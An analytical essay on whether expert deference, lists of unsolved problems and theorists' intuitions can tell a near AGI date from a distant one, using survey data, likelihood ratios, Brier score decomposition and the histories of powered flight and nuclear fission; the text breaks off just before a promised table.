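# Expert Deference, Lists of Unsolved Difficulties and Theorists' Intuitions as Methods for Dating AGI

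## What an AGI date is and three informal ways of guessing one

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An AGI date is the year in which such AI arrives. Some forecasters estimate that year by extrapolating trends in computing power or test scores. Many people use less formal methods, such as adopting an expert's date, listing what AI still cannot do, or trusting an experienced theorist's sense of how much work is left. People use all three of these methods to argue for both near and distant dates.

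### Probabilities, medians and what they leave out

A fuller forecast than a single date gives the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070. People usually quote the median date, which is the year when that probability reaches 50%, and someone who says "AGI in 2040" rarely means to rule out 2039 or 2041.

The median alone leaves out much of a forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. People who hear only one of these figures will either worry about next year or plan for the middle of the century, depending on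 which one they hear.

The way Grace and colleagues built that curve matters for reading it. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If F_i(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, the combined forecast for n respondents is

F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)) / n

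and the median date is the year t at which F(t) reaches one half.

Averaging forecasts can produce an unstable median. Suppose half of a panel is sure that AGI will come by 2036 and the other half is sure that it will come after 2100. The average probability reaches 50% by 2036 and stays there until 2100, so a few people changing their minds could move the median by 64 years. Real panels are less cleanly split, but their answers do vary widely. In the 2023 survey, some researchers gave dates in the next few years and others gave dates hundreds of years ahead, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. A wide combined curve may come from people who are each unsure or from people who are each quite sure of different dates, and the curve alone does not show which.

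Some medians are also conditional on AGI arriving at all. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026 it asked panelists for the probability that most of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then asked when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% to the first question. For the second, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports expert medians of a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one treats these medians as a single person's forecast, which is only roughly right, multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The date with even odds then falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, rather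 than in 2050.

### Three definitions and the dates attached to them

Grace and colleagues asked respondents about two targets. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when the same is true of every occupation. For both, respondents had to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether anyone would adopt them. LEAP's 2026 definition of AGI differs on nearly every point.

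| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | AGI in LEAP's 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance |
| Cost | Below human cost | Below human cost | At most five times human cost |
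| Physical work | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Availability | Feasible to build | Feasible to build | On sale as a commercial system |
| Median date | 2047 | 2116 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The first two medians are 69 years apart, which is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. One guess, from the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is that some respondents took full automation to mean that employers had adopted the machines, although the question was explicitly about feasibility alone. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), of the policy research organisation RAND, make the same mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where they describe full automation of labour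 as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

LEAP's target is in most respects easier than HLMI. An AI could meet it while costing more than the professionals it outperforms and without being able to wire a house. Yet LEAP's experts, answering in 2026, gave it a slightly later median than researchers gave HLMI in 2023. The two groups were different people answering different questions, so the later median doesn't show that experts changed their minds.

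Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one: an AI with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; businesses adopt it widely; and its effects show up in productivity, employment or national security. After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before the gains appeared across manufacturing. Software spreads much faster than electric motors did, so that lag may be a poor guide to AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

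Loose definitions can put AGI in the past. One contributor to a 2024 discussion on the web forum LessWrong held that AGI had existed since at least 2022, because ChatGPT was artificial, was general and was an intelligence. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, observes that even people who are relatively relaxed about the risk of catastrophe now give dates of ten years, five years or "negative two months". Other forecasts don't define AGI. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, reads "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how anyone will grade it a year from now. The LessWrong contributor could already mark it correct, while someone who means the full automation of labour might look at the same machines in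 2028 and mark it wrong.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems can now solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics, but they still cannot do many ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve such problems but cannot be his video editor. He attributes this to missing abilities to learn, but still expects superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human experts, by 2030.

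Progress on software has been quick. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a set success rate. In April 2026, the best figure at 80% success was an hour and a half. In May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached three hours and six minutes. That was already within the range that LEAP's experts and superforecasters had just predicted for the end of the year.

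Informed people who look at all this still disagree, in some cases by decades. In *Paul Christiano*, another of Patel's November interviews, the head of the Alignment Research Center gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. As of May, the median forecast among LEAP's experts for something much weaker was 2050. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, but he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that even if it does, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

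Differing definitions account for part of this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people still disagree substantially when they share a definition and have the same information, and that people in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Some forecasts differ less than their headline years suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, whose median for full automation is 2040. These dates are 13 years apart, but they refer to different events. Patel also asked both how likely it was that an explosive improvement would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Patel reports that both thought the difference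 fairly small, given what either number would mean for the world.

### Deference, obstacle lists and intuition

In December 2024 Kaj Sotala, who had earlier co-written a study of famous AI predictions, noticed that many people on LessWrong expected AGI within about five years but said little about why. *What are the strongest arguments for very short timelines* listed the reasons he kept seeing, which were that staff at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to believe it, that it felt intuitive given recent progress, or that the person had thought about it a lot but was not going to explain. Seven years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had written an essay criticising similarly thin reasons for believing the opposite, that AGI was far away.

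The appeal to company staff is an example of deference, which means adopting someone's forecast because of who they are, without checking their reasons. News reports encourage a stronger form of it. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the defence news site Defense One that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Deference can also support a distant date. Sotala doubted the five-year forecasts because most AI researchers did not share them, and he cited the 2023 survey, which gave even odds in either 23 or 92 years, depending on the wording. He was asking for better arguments, so he was not deferring blindly. But a reader who adopted either number from him without looking further would also be deferring, though to a larger group than OpenAI's staff.

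An obstacle list names abilities or breakthroughs that AI lacks and needs. In its usual form the list is an argument for waiting longer. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, supports a later date by saying that language models lack key reasoning abilities and that better hardware and more training data are bringing diminishing returns. (The researcher in the title is Kokotajlo, who had moved his median to 2034 in January. The article appeared in October; by late November he was telling Patel to expect superintelligence in 2027.)

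A list can also support a near date, if its author thinks the items are easy. One person who answered Sotala's question, and who had a research background in human cognition, granted that language models lacked two important things, memory for particular events and the ability to keep learning under their own direction. They conceded that those gaps "would appear to imply long timelines", but argued that the first was fairly easy to improve, since developers had hardly tried, and that the second would largely follow from it, along with the capacity for long tasks. They therefore expected AGI within five years. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also combines a list with a near date. Asked in September 2026 why an explosion of superintelligence might not have happened by 2036, he pointed to models' weak judgement in research and engineering. But he guessed, as 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*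 ("How far are we from RSI?", where RSI means AI improving itself), that AI may need only three to four years to surpass top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer.

The third method relies on a theorist's intuition about how much progress is still needed. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, argued in 2024 that the industry's preoccupation with language models had set AGI back by five to ten years, and Voss also uses this remark to support a later date. Such an estimate requires imagining how far the field would have come on another path, which can't be measured. Another person who answered Sotala favored an earlier date, and had been predicting for several years that AGI would arrive in about 2027. This forecaster gave some reasons publicly, including a low estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, but kept the full case private and admitted to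 falling somewhat into "the annoying category" of people who do that.

These examples show that each method can produce almost any date, depending on which insiders one trusts, how hard the listed problems look or whose intuition one consults. The methods may still be worth something, because some of the people using them may be picking up real evidence. Their value depends on whether the insiders' opinions, the lists and the theorists' intuitions would be different if AGI were five years away than if it were fifty.

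## What a method must do to tell a near date from a distant one

Yudkowsky argued against confident talk of distant AGI in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Much of the essay concerns social pressure. A fire alarm lets people leave a building without looking foolish, and Yudkowsky expected that no event short of AGI itself would do the same for people worried about AI. His claim about evidence matters more for dating AGI. When an expert says a technology is fifty years away, the expert is often reporting a state of mind, roughly "I don't see how to do this". Yudkowsky argued that this state of mind feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two.

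People once said, correctly, that powered flight was decades away. But Wilbur Wright said the same thing two years before he and his brother flew, so a listener couldn't have used the remark to tell whether flight was near or distant.

Yudkowsky thought AGI could still feel distant shortly before it arrives. To know that it is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each will be to find, and he thought people rarely understand a problem that well until they have nearly solved it. The date also depends on whoever knows the most, so a typical researcher may have no idea how to proceed while the leading project is months from finishing. A few insiders might see AGI coming, though Yudkowsky doubted that even they could often do so more than a year or two ahead.

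The argument also applies to optimists. Yudkowsky guessed that excited futurists had been saying for decades that flight was imminent before it came. If so, their excitement in 1902 was no better a guide to when flight would arrive than the sceptics' doubt.

### Measuring evidence with a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio makes the claim exact. Take two hypotheses, that AGI is about five years away (near) and that it is about fifty years away (far), and suppose for simplicity that nothing else is possible. For any observation E,

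likelihood ratio = P(E if near) / P(E if far)

and Bayes' rule gives

odds of near to far after E = odds before E × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 does not change the odds. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1:4, which is a 20% chance that AGI is near. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if near | Probability if far | Likelihood ratio | Chance of near afterwards |
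|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading experts see no path to AGI | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Leading experts see a path | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 33% |
| Something five times likelier if AGI is near | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 56% |

When leading experts say they see no path to AGI, the probability of a near date falls by only about one percentage point, because they would be almost as likely to say this if AGI were near as if it were distant. Their statement feels like strong support for a distant date because it is what one would expect if AGI were far away.

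Asking more experts is of limited help because they all lack the same knowledge. If ten experts answered independently, multiplying ten such ratios would bring the chance down to about 13%, but their answers are closer to one observation than to ten.

Experts' rarer answer, that they see a path to AGI, is more informative than the common one, provided that they don't give it too readily. If they gave it in 10% of cases whether AGI was near or far, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the answer would not help tell a near date from a distant one.

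A ratio of five is ordinary in weather forecasting. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, gives an invented year in which forecasters predicted rain on 82 of the 105 wet days and 38 of the 260 dry ones. Their rain forecasts were 5.3 times as common on wet days as on dry days. Meteorologists can calculate such figures because they have hundreds of days to count, but there is no comparable set of cases for AGI. Yudkowsky made this point about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go. He argued that someone who had watched a thousand Earths might know that a win at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, but people have watched only one.

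The entries in the table are open to dispute. Someone who thinks that leading experts would see the path in half of all near cases would replace 0.90 with 0.50. Hearing that they see none would then cut the chance of near from 20% to 12%. Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and people who trust expert doubt is about this number, the share of near cases in which leading experts still see no path.

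### Correct odds without a warning

A LessWrong comment on the essay describes a correct forecast that gives no warning. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty after nineteen failures, or ninety, because each roll is independent of the others. Even just before rolling the 1, the player correctly expects to need twenty more rolls.

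The figure of twenty comes from a short calculation. Let W be the expected number of rolls. The player always makes one roll, and 19 times out of 20 is then back at the start, so W = 1 + (19/20)W, which gives W = 20. (The median is lower: by the fourteenth roll, a 1 has more likely than not appeared.)

Suppose the player announces a 5% chance of a 1 before every roll. Over thousands of rolls, about 5% will be 1s, so the forecasts are very well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities match the frequencies. But they have no discrimination, which is the ability to give different outputs when the event is near and when it is far. The player says 5% whether or not the next roll will be a 1, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Yudkowsky suspected that the best forecasters of past inventions were in this position. They would have said that an invention could come tomorrow or in decades, whether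 it was a day away or decades away.

A method that tells near dates from distant ones but gets the number of years wrong is easier to repair than one that can't tell them apart. A forecaster might say 100 years when a technology is 50 years away, and 10 years when it is 5 years away. A listener who knows this habit can halve each number. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration, which they call reliability. But it cannot improve resolution, which is a forecast's ability to sort cases into groups that turn out differently.

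The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, contains both. If a forecaster gives event i a probability x_i, and y_i is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score over N forecasts is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (x_i − y_i)²

and lower is better. Now group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let n_k be the number of forecasts in group k, x_k their shared probability, o_k the fraction of that group's events that happened, and o the fraction across all groups. The same score then splits into three terms:

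Brier score = (1/N) × Σ n_k(x_k − o_k)² − (1/N) × Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calls this split a standard method in forecast verification. The first term penalizes poor calibration. The second term, resolution, is subtracted and counts in the forecaster's favor. The third measures how hard the events are to predict, which the forecaster cannot control.

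The die player has only one group, in which x_k, o_k and o are all 0.05. Calibration error and resolution are both zero, so the score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A forecaster of inventions who has some insight judges 1,000 cases, of which 50 come true. The forecaster gives a probability of 23% in 100 cases and 3% in the other 900, and the inventions arrive at those frequencies. Calibration error is still zero, but resolution is 0.0036, so the score improves to 0.0439.

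That is a small reward for a useful skill. Someone who said 0% every time would score 0.05, barely worse than the die player. JWGFVR warns that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. Simple track records have the same problem, because a person who predicts every January that AGI won't arrive that year will be right every year but one.

Resolution and discrimination are closely related. To measure resolution, one groups the forecasts and compares the outcomes that followed, whereas to measure discrimination, one groups the outcomes and compares the forecasts made beforehand, as the likelihood ratio does.

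### Whether inventions behave like the die

Another LessWrong reader objected that people can study AI and learn more about it, which they can't do with a die. This is a fair objection to using a die as a model of AI. A steady chance per year is only one way that inventions might arrive. When people can see progress accumulate, they may also be able to see that the remaining wait is getting shorter.

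Visible progress isn't quite enough, though. Suppose the game ends when the tenth 1 appears. The expected wait starts at 200 rolls and falls by 20 with each 1, so a player who keeps count gets plenty of warning. Now suppose instead that each 1 has a one in ten chance of ending the game. The expected wait again starts at 200 rolls, but it is still 200 after any 1 that doesn't end the game, even the ninth. The 1s come at the same rate under both rules, but under the second the player can't tell how many more it will take.

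Yudkowsky's view of AI resembles the one-in-ten rule. He expected people to be about as unsure after each breakthrough as before it, because they still wouldn't know how many more were needed to reach AGI.

Katja Grace (2021), who had helped run an AI Impacts survey of researchers, disagreed. Most of her reply is about embarrassment and how groups respond to danger, but she also found it confusing that Yudkowsky expected things to look basically similar until AGI. She thought the evidence would keep changing until then, and she warned against treating today's uncertainty as permanent. She advised choosing measurable benchmarks early, before social incentives distort people's judgement of them, and measuring and publicising how far away they are.

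Her historical cases help her less here. She lists dangers that people took seriously without any single decisive moment. One is the hole in the ozone layer, which a few worried people investigated before the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the ozone depletion hypothesis in 1976. Such cases show that gradual evidence can establish that a danger is real, but not that it can establish when an invention will arrive. People have sometimes been sure that something was possible without having any idea of the date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Leo Szilard. He was the first person to foresee nuclear chain reactions, but in 1939 he could not have told the US government that a bomb would be ready to test in six years.

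Still, AI's progress has been easy to see. 80,000 Hours, in *what the hell happened with agi timelines*, describes AI as having become a bit more useful every month for years. Some forecasters tie their dates to measurements of that progress. In 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because the group had switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measure. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. If the length of tasks AI can complete had stopped growing, the same approach would presumably have given a later date. The forecast therefore depends on a measurement that could well differ depending on whether AGI is near or far.

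But a trend shows only how fast AI is improving, and estimating a date for AGI also requires knowing how far AI still has to go. *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this objection. MIRI regards attempts to match a given amount of computing power to human-level intelligence as almost pure speculation. It also thinks that, now that AI has overcome so many of the old obstacles, the remaining gap consists mostly of intangibles.

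Even so, MIRI would be surprised if superintelligence were still more than twenty years away, and it bases this guess partly on how much AI has improved with better algorithms and greater scale. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the 2017 essay, in which nothing looks different until the end. It fits reasonably well with a weaker reading, in which visible progress might be strong evidence against a fifty-year wait but do little to distinguish two years from ten.

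### Testing a method before AGI arrives

Sarma and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing until AGI either arrives or demonstrably fails to, and point out that AGI forecasters have no resolved predictions to calibrate against. A method's ability to tell near events from distant ones is easier to test than its calibration, because the same method also produces forecasts about other things.

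A fair test using past technologies needs both what experts said shortly before a technology arrived and what they said when it was decades away or never came. People tend to collect the embarrassing remarks made just before a success, which supply only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. Single cases can also mislead. If a technology has a steady 2% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is fifty years, yet about 4% of the time it will arrive within two. An expert who says fifty years and sees it arrive in two may just have been unlucky. Many such misses, in a sample not selected for them, would be harder to attribute to bad luck.

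Forecasts of intermediate milestones can be checked sooner. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, so any probability that a forecaster gave to that happening by the end of the year can now be scored. With enough milestones, one can check whether a method gave higher probabilities to those that arrived on time than to those that didn't. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to track more of them. But skill at predicting milestones may not carry over to AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learnt mostly that a machine could play chess without techniques that generalise. Someone who predicted that win may have understood chess very well without understanding much about AGI.

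How forecasts change over time also matters. MIRI notes that fusion power has famously been twenty years away for fifty years. As with the die, an unchanging forecast can be sound. But if "twenty years away" means a 5% chance each year, there was only about an 8% chance that fusion would not arrive in those fifty years. The forecasts gave no warning, and they were probably poorly calibrated too.

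Forecasts of AGI have moved much more. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that the community forecast for general AI on the prediction site Metaculus went from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. The remaining wait fell by 18 years, from 28 to 10, in two years. Two of those 18 years are uninformative, because the wait would have shortened by that much even if the forecast had stayed at 2049. The other 16 came from forecasters changing their minds, and it's too early to say whether they were detecting a nearer AGI or overreacting to ChatGPT.

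Later swings in opinion give more reason for doubt. 80,000 Hours reports that scepticism about near dates spread during 2025, and that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. If AI was improving steadily throughout, changes in mood probably caused at least some of these swings.

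## What leading scientists said shortly before powered flight and nuclear energy

Writers who warn against trusting expert doubt often cite three remarks. Wilbur Wright said in despair in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that atomic energy was "moonshine", and Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant ten percent. Only Wright's remark gives a date. Yudkowsky relies on all three in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

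### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he believed flight was possible and saw a slight chance of fame and fortune in it. He and his brother Orville, who ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, were about to test their first glider at Kitty Hawk, on the North Carolina coast. The glider disappointed them. They had calculated that it would lift a pilot in a wind of about 21 miles per hour with its wings tilted three degrees, but it needed more than 25 miles per hour and almost twenty degrees, according to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*. The bigger glider they brought in 1901 produced about a third of the lift they expected. It also sometimes turned left when Wilbur steered right, and one crash split his forehead.

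Flying magazine reports that Orville remembered Wilbur saying, on their journey home in August 1901, that man would not fly within a thousand years. Wilbur himself gave the figure as fifty years in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, when he was already famous for his flights in France. In the speech, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, he confessed to the prediction and said he had distrusted himself ever since. So the best-known bad forecast in aviation is a joke Wilbur told against himself seven years later, and his brother remembered a number twenty times as large. Neither figure looks like an estimate, since Wilbur was miserable at the time about results he couldn't explain.

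The same results led the brothers to build a small wind tunnel. According to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, they had decided that the published tables of air pressure were useless for designing an aeroplane, and they tested more than a hundred wing surfaces over the winter. They flew on 17 December 1903, just under 28 months after leaving Kitty Hawk in disgust.

Optimism in the wider field also fell as powered flight got closer. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wrights recalled "high hope that the age of flying was at hand" between 1885 and 1900. Then the inventor Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, two leading glider pilots died in experiments, and the public lost heart. Someone who relied on the general mood would have expected flight soon when it was still ten or fifteen years away, then given up on it about three years before it happened.

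### Rutherford's moonshine

Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. In 1932 two of his colleagues, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Newspapers promised boundless energy, and Rutherford responded to these claims in September 1933 at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

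Accounts differ on whether Rutherford limited his claim to the means and knowledge of his day. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version from the New York press in which he spoke only of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. That limited claim was right. The London *Times*, as quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, had him dismissing anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms, with no such limit in that sentence. Many years later the physicist Edward Teller told Web of Stories that Rutherford had spent over twenty minutes calling such people complete fools and saying it would never happen, a prediction that was badly wrong.

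The arithmetic was certainly on his side. In a 1936 lecture he explained that each lithium nucleus released about 17 million electronvolts when it split, but that only about one proton in 100 million scored a hit. If each proton carries one million electronvolts, then

energy in / energy out = (100 million × 1 million) / 17 million ≈ 6 million

so the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. Albert Einstein compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. When Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942, they used neutrons and uranium. Nobody knew in 1933 that a uranium nucleus could split.

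Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument *Advent calendar #23* summarises, thinks that Rutherford saw what neutrons might do and played it down to delay a dreadful weapon for as long as possible. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford approached the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence to suggest that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the nation's defence. In the 1936 lecture he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only someone could produce slow ones without using much energy. But Badash and colleagues can't tell whether his approach to the secretary reflected a real intuition or was idle chatter. They also cite a private letter of 1922 in which he told a friend not to be alarmed, because if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. He had no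 reason to mislead the public in a private letter, but he wrote it ten years before the neutron was discovered. If Jenkin is right, people who deferred to Rutherford in 1933 adopted a forecast that he didn't hold.

### Fermi's ten percent

By the end of January 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process they called fission. A chain reaction would also require each fission to release enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, and nobody had measured how many it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted his colleagues to keep the subject secret in case the number was high enough. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Szilard approached him around the start of February.

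*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, recounts an exchange between Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi about whether a chain reaction was possible. Fermi called it a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. The page conflates this conversation with Szilard's first idea of a chain reaction in 1933, but it took place in 1939, after the discovery of fission. The date affects how foolish Fermi looks, because ten percent would have been a generous estimate in 1933.

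Fermi was estimating the chance that a chain reaction was possible at all, not when one would happen. One success doesn't show that his figure was too low, since events with a ten percent chance do sometimes happen. *If Anyone Builds It* asks what physical argument he could have had. Weart (1976) reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Fermi thought a splitting nucleus was unlikely to release enough neutrons. He was guessing about a quantity that had not been measured, and he then measured it. By mid-March he, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Within days Fermi had reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

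Yudkowsky also recalls a remark by Fermi, from about 1940, that useful nuclear power was fifty years off, but he admits that he didn't keep the citation. Without one, the remark shouldn't be counted alongside Wright's "fifty years".

In April 1939 Niels Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that they could not expect to separate enough uranium-235, the rare form that fissions most readily, to make a bomb, because it would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was right about the difficulty and roughly right about the effort required, but he took the scale of that effort as proof that no country would make it. The United States then spent two billion dollars on the bomb. The effort also achieved more than Bohr expected, because a bomb needed much less uranium-235 than earlier estimates suggested. Those estimates had run to tons, but in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a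 few kilograms would be enough.

### Whether anyone should have believed Szilard

Szilard had been right for more than five years. Irritated by reports of Rutherford's talk, he realised in 1933 that if some element gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for patents from 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep one secret, warning of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. If people can recognise a correct forecaster in advance, Szilard should have been easy to recognise.

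Szilard first took Rutherford a scheme for a chain reaction that used charged particles, which Rutherford knew would nearly always miss the nucleus. By Szilard's own account, Rutherford threw him out of the office. Szilard's secret patent then paired beryllium with carbon and relied on a particle made of two neutrons, which nobody had observed. Teller blamed the choice of beryllium on poor measurements of atomic weights, which made it seem that beryllium would release a neutron with very little energy input. British physicists thought the whole idea unworkable, and Weart agrees that the mechanisms Szilard was then considering would not have worked. A careful reader in 1934 would have rejected the patent, and would have been wrong only about its central idea, the chain reaction.

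Szilard, who had thought about nuclear chain reactions longer than anyone, nearly gave up on the idea himself. After experiments with beryllium and then indium failed, he wrote to the British Admiralty in the last days of December 1938 asking to withdraw his patent. That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium where they expected radium. This turned out to be the first evidence of fission, the process that would make a chain reaction possible. Szilard cabled a month later to cancel his request.

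Reputation would not have shown which expert to trust either. In his Nobel lecture of December 1935, Frédéric Joliot-Curie said he expected scientists to learn to set off explosive nuclear chain reactions. A few weeks later Bohr, also a Nobel laureate, said that the more physicists learnt about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

The Soviet physicist Lev Landau made the most useful forecast of those years in 1934, though he gave no date. Asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he replied that it looked that way with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released further neutrons, "one is all set". Anyone who had noted this condition could have checked it against the measurements of March 1939, and would have had more than three years' warning of the first reactor and six of the bomb.

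The discovery of fission changed many physicists' minds, and they began to take nuclear energy seriously. Robert Oppenheimer "proved" that fission was impossible, saw the evidence on an oscilloscope a few hours later, and was soon talking about bombs. On 25 January 1939 John Dunning wrote in his laboratory notebook at Columbia, "Here is real atomic energy!" Even so, Badash and colleagues conclude that most nuclear physicists in 1939 believed a weapon was too distant to need much thought, and that the next generation would build it if anyone did.

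### Knowledge at the leading edge

Yudkowsky attributes such failed predictions to a gap in knowledge between the best-informed group and most other experts. He argues that when a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed group knows, while most other experts judge how far away it is by how hard the problem feels with the ideas and tools they have.

By October 1905 the Wrights could circle and stay up for half an hour, yet the press and public still hardly knew of them, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. They did not fly in public until 1908. If engineers had been asked in 1906 when powered flight would arrive, their median answer might well have been decades away, even though it had already happened. In 1942, wartime secrecy similarly kept physicists outside the Chicago project from knowing what it had achieved.

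But the argument does not explain the remarks that made it famous, because Wilbur Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939 were in the leading groups. Yudkowsky recognizes this and naturally concludes that if they couldn't see the breakthroughs coming, other people had even less chance. I think a different conclusion is at least as important.

 

In both cases, nobody yet had the missing knowledge, so asking the leaders instead of the average expert would not have produced a better date and might have produced a worse one. Octave Chanute, an engineer who had written a standard survey of flying machines, watched the Wrights' glides in August 1901 and was impressed, but the Wrights, who knew exactly how far their results fell short, wanted to give up.

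It is also hard to tell in advance who the leaders are. In 1901 an outsider would probably have chosen Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had flown steam-driven models in 1896 and had $25,000 from the US government, with the prospect of another $25,000. Langley believed he only had to enlarge his model to carry a man. His full-size machine crashed twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. Someone who deferred to him would have expected flight soon and got the date about right, but for a reason unrelated to the machine that flew. The decisive experiment for nuclear energy, in 1938, came from two chemists who were not looking for a source of energy.

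### Remembered because they were wrong

People repeat these stories because the experts look silly in them. In April 1914, Rutherford told the US National Academy of Sciences that controlling the rate of radioactive decay did not "at present seem at all promising". He was right to be doubtful, since the first reactor was more than 28 years away, but hardly anyone repeats this remark.

Badash and colleagues come closer to a fair sample. To learn why fission came as such a surprise, they gathered what scientists had said about atomic energy over the previous four decades, hopeful or not. The table gives a selection.

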